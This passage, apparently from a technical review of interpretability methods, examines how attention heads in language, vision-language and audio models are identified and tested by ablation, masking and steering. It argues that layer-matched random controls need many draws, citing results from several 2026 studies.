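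The cumulative ablation gave a consistent result for the same model. Removing the 800 heads with the highest novelty scores lowered accuracy by 8 points, from 71.5% to 63.5%, while the median random order lowered it to below 50%. But removing 130 novelty heads from around layers 16 to 35 lowered accuracy by 15 points. Their location could plausibly explain the larger drop, but they may also match the novelty template less closely than the top 800 do.

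For 103 of the 130 repetition heads, the researchers had to take a novelty head from another layer, typically three layers away and at most five. These 20 layers have 64 heads each, or 1,280 in total, and would contain about 600 novelty heads if those were as common there as in the average model. That the researchers had to look elsewhere so often suggests that novelty heads are scarce in many of these layers, unless they used a stricter definition for this test. If novelty heads are scarce there, removing them first would mostly spare the layers where the top repetition heads are.

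### How far the smaller test can be trusted

The substitutes also weaken the comparison. If they came mostly from earlier, more fragile layers, part of the 15-point loss would reflect their position. The novelty control matches layers only approximately, so position could still explain some of the difference between 15 and 5.5 points.

The random sets have a different limitation, because the researchers drew them only from heads that match neither template, and these may include an unusually large share of the vital heads. An ordinary layer-matched draw would also contain repetition and novelty heads, whose removal did less damage per head in this test. Removing the heads in such a draw would probably still do more damage than removing 130 repetition heads, unless most of the draw were repetition heads.

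The match in damage was also imperfect. Ablating the random sets lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.090 nats, compared with 0.059 for the repetition heads, although ablating the repetition heads reduced accuracy more. With 200 prompts, a 5.5-point loss in accuracy is a net change of 11 answers. Ablating at least one random set of 25 heads reduced accuracy by 8.5 points, more than ablating all 130 repetition heads did. Ablation effects are also rarely additive, so the per-head figures are only a rough guide.

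These results come from one model, so they do not show that position explains the novelty ranking's 14-point advantage across all 17 models. They also do little to weaken the function-vector result, because its 42.6-point gap is much larger than any effect of position seen in this test.

In every model, novelty heads tended to attend to the symbols that people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.37. This attention could be useful, since the odd symbol is also the right answer in five of the eight patterns. But because removing novelty heads did so little damage, the researchers suggest that the attention may be a by-product of the model's design and training. Still, removing 130 novelty heads caused a loss of 15 points, which makes it harder to regard them all as idle. Pinier and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B on eight tasks, and on seven of them removing novelty heads did less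 damage than the median random order. However, if novelty heads are in layers that tolerate removal, the same result could appear on many tasks.

The paper acknowledges that the random orders in its main comparison "matched the ablated head count but not the layer distribution", and that "layer-matched controls would help separate head selection from network location". One practical obstacle is that layer-matched controls have to be made separately for each of the five rankings, whereas the same uniform random orders can serve as the baseline for all of them, so five orders per model would become 25.

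Layer-matched controls for the 130 repetition heads would be easy to draw, because the same 20 layers contain about 1,150 other heads. A researcher could use many such controls, as *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* does with up to 250 draws.

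## Heads that track images and speakers: layer-matched random sets drawn many times

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, by Md Abdul Kadir and Daniel Sonntag, uses 250 draws in testing two claims that had each rested on a single draw. Both claims date from 2026 and concern vision-language models, which read an image together with a text prompt. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau identified heads that attend to whichever panel of a comic strip the model is describing. When they forced these heads to attend to a panel of their choice, the model's answer followed that choice 83.1% of the time. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues identified heads that attend to the part of an image that a question refers to, and measured the damage when these heads could not attend to the image.

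According to Kadir and Sonntag, Gandikota and Bau compared their heads with one random set of 100 heads from layers 20 to 35, and Park and colleagues compared theirs with one random set of 20. A set that is no better than random will beat one random set half the time. The two studies also used different tests, so it is unknown how either study's heads would have done on the other study's test.

### Twelve rankings and two tests

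Both studies score a head by how much attention it gives to the correct part of the image:

M_h = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σ_{i∈Q} Σ_{j∈T} A_ij

Here A_ij is the attention that head h gives to token j from token i, T contains the image tokens of the correct region, and Q contains the tokens whose attention the researcher counts. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices that this score leaves open:

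- **The question** either gives a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or names an object ("Find the truck.").
- **The tokens in Q** are the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the words of the model's answer.
- **The images** are comic panels or photographs.

This makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 rankings of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, and the researchers took the top 100 of each. The model has 1,152 heads, so two uniform random sets of 100 would share about nine. Rankings that differed only in the images shared a median of 84 heads, compared with 55 for those that differed only in the kind of question and 49 for those that differed only in the tokens in Q. Lists from two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads, so very little of the difference is noise.

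The steering test uses a grid of four photographs and a question with four possible answers, one for each photograph. The researchers steer a set of heads towards one photograph by adding 10,000 to the heads' attention logits there (the raw scores that the model converts into shares of attention) and subtracting 10,000 on the rest of the image. The steering score is

P(correct answer, heads steered to the right photograph) − P(correct answer, heads steered to a wrong one)

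If these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.25, the score is 0.35. The masking test instead stops the heads from attending to any part of the image. Its score is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct answer when the photograph shows the object in question, minus the drop when the photograph is unrelated. The model is already guessing when the photograph is unrelated, so in practice the score is the drop on the matching photograph.

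These are the results for five of the 12 rankings. The control columns give the average for layer-matched random sets, and p is the rank p-value:

| Ranking | Steering score | Steering controls | p | Masking score | Masking controls | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics, position, last token (as in *Gaze Heads*) | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.43 | −0.009 | −0.002 | 1.00 |
| Comics, object, last token | −0.303 | 0.303 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.38 |
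| Comics, object, question words | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.14 | 0.116 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Photographs, object, question words | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.43 | 0.126 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Photographs, object, answer words | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

None of the 12 sets steered significantly better than its controls, and the lowest p-value was 0.14. Single layer-matched draws scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and single draws from any layer scored from −0.36 to +0.77. With only one draw, a researcher could have concluded that almost any of these sets was much better or much worse than random.

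The masking results are far clearer. With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, and Holm's correction for multiple tests multiplies the lowest of 12 p-values by 12, so no ranking could have passed. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 sets for each of the two rankings that name an object and count attention from the question's words. Both rankings scored higher than all 250 sets, which gives p = 1/251, or 0.004, and 0.048 after the correction. Their scores were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the control average. Other groups of heads whose masking might cause general damage, such as all the heads in three neighbouring layers or 400 random heads, never scored above 0.025.

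### Why the same heads pass one test and fail the other

Stopping 100 random heads from attending to the image hardly affects the answer, because more than a thousand others can still attend to it. The effects of the masking controls therefore cluster around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007, and a set that the model relies on stands out. Steering random heads, however, can change the answer a great deal. A bias of 10,000 makes a head give almost all its attention to the chosen region, which overrides the attention pattern used to rank the head.

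Much of that attention also comes from places the researcher did not mean to disturb. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) traced this in Ultravox, a model that listens to speech, using the same kind of bias at the same strength. Only 7% of the attention that the target gained came from the competing parts of the recording, while 37% came from the text of the prompt and 56% from the *attention sink*, an early token that receives attention the model is not using. If the same happens in Qwen3-VL-8B, strong steering also takes the heads' attention away from the question, which could change the answer unpredictably. Neither the layers of the random sets nor how much they attended to images accounted for their steering scores.

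A small trial suggests that steering failed to single out these heads because it was too strong, not because the heads are ordinary. With a bias of 3 instead of 10,000, the two sets that had passed the masking test steered at 0.869 and 0.789, while their controls averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Kadir and Sonntag used only five controls for each set, so the p-value could not be lower than 0.167.

In Das's study, however, the discovered heads did stand out under strong steering. At full strength, the top 100 heads of Ultravox steered the model to the right speaker on 99.0% of trials, compared with 66.3% for the best of ten layer-matched sets. The two studies use different models and score answers differently, so it is unclear why the discovered heads stand out in only one of them.

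The masking test also helps explain why the choice of tokens in Q matters so much. Masking the photograph-based set only while the model processed the question and options had the full effect (0.140), but masking it only at the last token had no effect. A ranking based on the last token therefore measures attention at a point where these heads' access to the image makes no difference.

### Matching on attention as well as layer

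The top-ranked heads attend to the image three to six times as much as their layer-matched controls. Masking might therefore do damage simply because it stops image-heavy heads from attending to the image. To test this, Kadir and Sonntag drew a second group of 20 controls for each ranking, replacing each top-ranked head with one from the same layer and the same fifth of the image-attention distribution. Every ranking that had beaten all its layer-matched controls on masking also beat all 20 of its new controls.

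Each fifth covers a broad range, and the top-ranked heads probably lie near the upper end of theirs, so the match may be loose. A simpler test gives stronger evidence that high image attention is not enough to make a set of heads necessary. The 100 heads with the most image attention in the whole model scored −0.002 on masking, although they include 38 to 48 of the heads in each set chosen from the question's words.

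Attention matching had a less consistent effect on the steering results. Four of the 12 sets now beat all 20 controls, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. But the rankings behind these four sets share many heads, so the four results are not independent. The averages of the attention-matched controls also still ranged from −0.29 to +0.43.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, used controls that match either the layer or the attention, but never both. In the main task, a model sees a marked point in one image and has to find the corresponding point in another, such as the same part of a similar object. Zhang selected heads through which the second image attends to the first (32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B) and trained only those heads' query and key weights. Three control sets of each kind received the same training:

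| Heads trained | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Selected heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
| Heads with similar attention, any layer | 67.9% | 58.0% |

Training random heads produced about nine-tenths of the improvement, much as retraining BERT made up for a poor choice of heads. The random heads in the same layers sent less than half as much attention between the images as the selected heads. The attention-matched heads sent 80% to 99% as much and did no better, so the amount of attention seems to matter little.

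Zhang concludes that neither layer nor attention explains the remaining advantage of two to four points. The controls rule out each explanation separately but not the two combined, because no control set contained heads that both lie in the right layers and attend strongly across the images. Such heads might do as well as the selected ones, and Zhang lists a control that uses them as future work.

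Before any training, the selected heads mattered much more on two other tasks, matching identical shapes and matching the same physical point in two photographs. When Zhang spread or shuffled each head's attention over the first image while keeping its total the same, accuracy on these tasks fell by 15 to 32 points. None of the 13 control sets caused a drop of more than 6.8 points. On the main task, the same changes to the selected heads shifted accuracy by less than four points, so the untrained models hardly used these heads for it. A set of heads can therefore be a good place to intervene even when a model does not depend on it.

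The study also gives a reason for caution about masking. When Zhang blocked the heads' attention to the first image in Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on identical shapes fell by 17.4 points. But the model's internal activity left its normal range on 49% of the items, and on the remaining items accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. Kadir and Sonntag blocked attention in the same way and did not try a version that keeps total attention constant. However, blocking their random sets of heads did almost no harm, which makes it less likely that the method alone caused the damage.

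### Overlap between audio heads and text heads

Das used layer matching to judge how many heads two rankings share. The study covers three audio language models, each built on a text-only model. Given audio of six people speaking in turn, the audio models must describe what one of them talks about, and they are correct on only 6% to 16% of trials.

Das ranked the heads by *selectivity*, the share of a head's attention to the six speakers that goes to the one in the question (the target). Suppose one head gives 12% of its attention to the target and 10% to each of the other five. Its selectivity is 12/62, or 0.19. A second head that gives 3% to the target and 0.2% to each of the others has a selectivity of 3/4, or 0.75. The score in *Gaze Heads* would rank the first head higher, because it depends only on attention to the target (12% against 3%).

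Das then gave each text-only model a written version of the task, ranked its heads the same way and compared the two top-100 lists. No text-only version of Qwen2-Audio's language model exists, so Das used a related model with the same layout.

| Audio model | Total heads | Shared heads | Expected, uniform | Expected, layer-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1,024 | 66 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Ultravox | 1,024 | 71 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
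| SALMONN | 1,600 | 74 | 6.3 | 19.5 |

The uniform column gives the expected overlap, which is 100² divided by the total number of heads. For the layer-matched column, Das repeatedly redrew one list at random, keeping the same number of heads in each layer. This overlap is two to three times the uniform one because both lists favour the middle layers. Layer location accounts for a sixth to a quarter of the overlap above the uniform expectation, and the rest is far more than chance. In 95% of the layer-matched draws, the lists shared no more than 30 heads in Qwen2-Audio, 26 in Ultravox and 25 in SALMONN.

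The choice of formula also changes the comparison between models. Under the uniform formula, the overlap in SALMONN is 12 times that expected by chance, compared with about seven times in the other two models. With layers matched, SALMONN and Ultravox are nearly equal at 3.8 and 3.6 times, and Qwen2-Audio is lower at 2.7 times.

The overlap does not show that shared heads work better than the rest of the list. Das steered each audio model with only its shared heads, then with random sets of the same size from the same top 100:

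| Audio model | Shared heads only | Random heads from the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Ultravox | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| SALMONN | 77.5% | 86.4% |

About 70% of the heads in each random set were also shared, so this comparison could detect only a large difference. Still, it shows that any two-thirds of the list is enough to produce most of the effect. Random sets from outside the top 100 did far worse, even when matched by layer.

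### A band of layers or each layer

Das distinguishes two ways of controlling for depth. A layer-matched draw picks the same number of random heads from each layer as the tested set has there, while a *band-matched* draw picks heads at random from the whole range of layers the set spans. Suppose a set has 12 heads, with one in layer 10, ten in layer 24 and one in layer 30. A layer-matched draw would include ten heads from layer 24, but a band-matched draw would spread the 12 heads over 21 layers and usually include at most one from layer 24. The random set in *Gaze Heads*, drawn from layers 20 to 35, is also only band-matched.

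In Ultravox, two band-matched sets of 100 heads steered the model correctly on 45.3% and 52.7% of trials. Ten layer-matched sets averaged 25.0%, and only two of them exceeded 45.3%. This suggests the two controls can differ substantially, but two band-matched draws are too few to establish this. If the two methods were equivalent, both band-matched sets would rank in the top four of the 12 about 9% of the time.

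Either kind of draw is a control only for the set whose layers it copies. Das also ranked Ultravox's heads by the *Gaze Heads* score, and steering with the top 100 reduced accuracy to 1.7%, from 8.0% with no intervention. Eight of the ten layer-matched random sets did better, but they copy the layers of the selectivity ranking, whose heads have an average layer of 22.8. The average for the *Gaze Heads* set is 6.2. Das makes no claim about whether this set is worse than chance, because 84 of its heads are in layers that the random sets never use.

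Depth also explains why the two rankings share only four heads in this model, fewer than the ten that the uniform formula predicts. Only 16 heads from the *Gaze Heads* ranking are in layers that the selectivity ranking uses, so the overlap could not have been greater than 16.

### The spread between draws

Matching the layers exactly does not make random sets behave alike. Das split each top 100 into the heads shared with the text model and the rest, and drew five layer-matched controls for each part from outside the top 100:

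| Model | Heads in set | Tested set | Five random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, unshared | 34 | 0.275 | 0.133 to 0.158 |
| Ultravox, unshared | 29 | 0.383 | 0.008 to 0.650 |
| SALMONN, unshared | 26 | 0.592 | 0.033 to 0.383 |
| Qwen2-Audio, shared | 66 | 0.975 | 0.075 to 0.233 |
| Ultravox, shared | 71 | 0.950 | 0.150 to 0.408 |
| SALMONN, shared | 74 | 0.775 | 0.067 to 0.450 |

A single random draw can mislead, as the 29 unshared heads in Ultravox show. They look 37 points better than chance when compared with the weakest of the five random sets and 27 points worse when compared with the strongest, even though all five sets have the same number of heads in every layer.

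Researchers often attach a confidence interval to such a comparison by *bootstrapping*, which means resampling the test items many times and recalculating the difference. This shows how much the result depends on which items were in the test, but every resample uses the same random heads. For the average of R random sets, the uncertainty is roughly

error² = (standard deviation between draws)² / R + (error from the test items)²

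Results for the five random control sets in Ultravox have a standard deviation of about 0.24. Each set was tested on 120 trials, so the error from trial sampling is about 0.04 if the trials are independent. With one random set, the total error is about 0.24, and quadrupling the number of trials barely changes it. Testing five sets reduces the error to about 0.11. Das therefore gives no bootstrap intervals for differences between a fixed set and a random control.

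Kadir and Sonntag report one such interval themselves. On another group of steering tasks, heads ranked by the *Gaze Heads* method scored 0.139 and a single layer-matched random set scored 0.102. The interval for the difference is 0.025 to 0.049, with a p-value below one in a billion. This shows that the ranked heads steer better than that one random set on tasks of this kind, but another random set might have scored higher than they did.

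Zhang shows one way to account for error from both the items and the random sets. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the selected heads' advantage over random heads in the same layers was 3.6 points, with an interval of 2.0–5.2 when Zhang resampled only the items. Resampling the three random sets as well widened the interval to 1.4–6.0. For InternVL3.5-8B, it widened from 0.8–3.4 to 0.2–4.1. Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow, because three sets are too few to estimate well how much such sets vary.

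### Nine draws on three language models

The problem is not confined to steering. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in language models and compared the effect of ablating them with the effect of ablating random heads in the same layers. Each comparison originally used a single random set. Xu then drew eight more sets for one version of the test and measured how often each model still completed a repeated pattern correctly:

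| Model | Intact | Original random set | Eight more sets, average | Eight more sets, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |

In OLMo 1B, the original set was typical. In Pythia 1B, ablating the original set made the model about nine times more accurate, and none of the other eight sets had as large an effect. Xu tried ablating the most likely responsible heads on their own but could not reproduce the improvement.

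Ablating the induction heads reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero in all three models, lower than ablating any of the random sets did. The direction of the result therefore did not depend on which random set was drawn, but in Pythia its size did. Pythia's accuracy with the induction heads ablated was 36 points lower than with the original random set ablated, but eight points lower than the average for the other eight sets.

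### How many draws are enough

Xu considers one draw enough when the random effect is small and goes in one direction, and recommends at least five when it is large or surprising. This advice is risky because a single draw cannot show how much results vary between draws. One of the five Ultravox controls scored 0.158, close to the one-in-six chance level, and would have looked unremarkable without the other four.

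Five draws are too few to show that a control is stable, though they can reveal an unstable one. After R draws, the probability that the next one falls outside their range is 2/(R + 1), which is a third after five draws, about 10% after 20 and less than 1% after 250.

For a significance test, the minimum depends on the threshold α and the number of rankings m:

R ≥ m/α − 1

At a threshold of 0.05, this gives 19 draws for one ranking and 239 for each of 12 rankings, if no random set matches the tested one. With 99 draws, up to four random sets can match it without raising the p-value for a single ranking above 0.05, so about 100 draws is a sensible default when each run takes little compute.

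Drawing more random sets does not make a small effect important. In a follow-up masking test with 100 controls, two of the last-token rankings beat every random set (p = 0.010), although they scored only 0.004 and 0.001 out of a possible 0.716. Such small scores were enough because the random sets' scores hardly varied.

One draw is enough when earlier draws have shown that the spread is small compared with the effect. Das suggests that an effect ten times the spread is safe. The gaps for the shared audio heads are only 1.5 to 5 times the spread, but any one of the 15 random sets drawn for them would have led to the same conclusion. The earlier draws must use the same model, test and set size. Going from about 30 heads to about 70 reduced the range in Ultravox from 0.64 to 0.26, but increased it in Qwen2-Audio from 0.03 to 0.16.

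Results from single draws can also be pooled across models. Kadir and Sonntag repeated the masking test on five more models with one random set for each ranking, and all the sets chosen from question or answer words beat their random sets. If the rankings were no better than chance, and each model is counted only once, the probability of five wins out of five would be 1/32, or about 0.03. This result supports a general claim about the ranking method, but a claim about the heads of any one of those models would need more random draws for that model.
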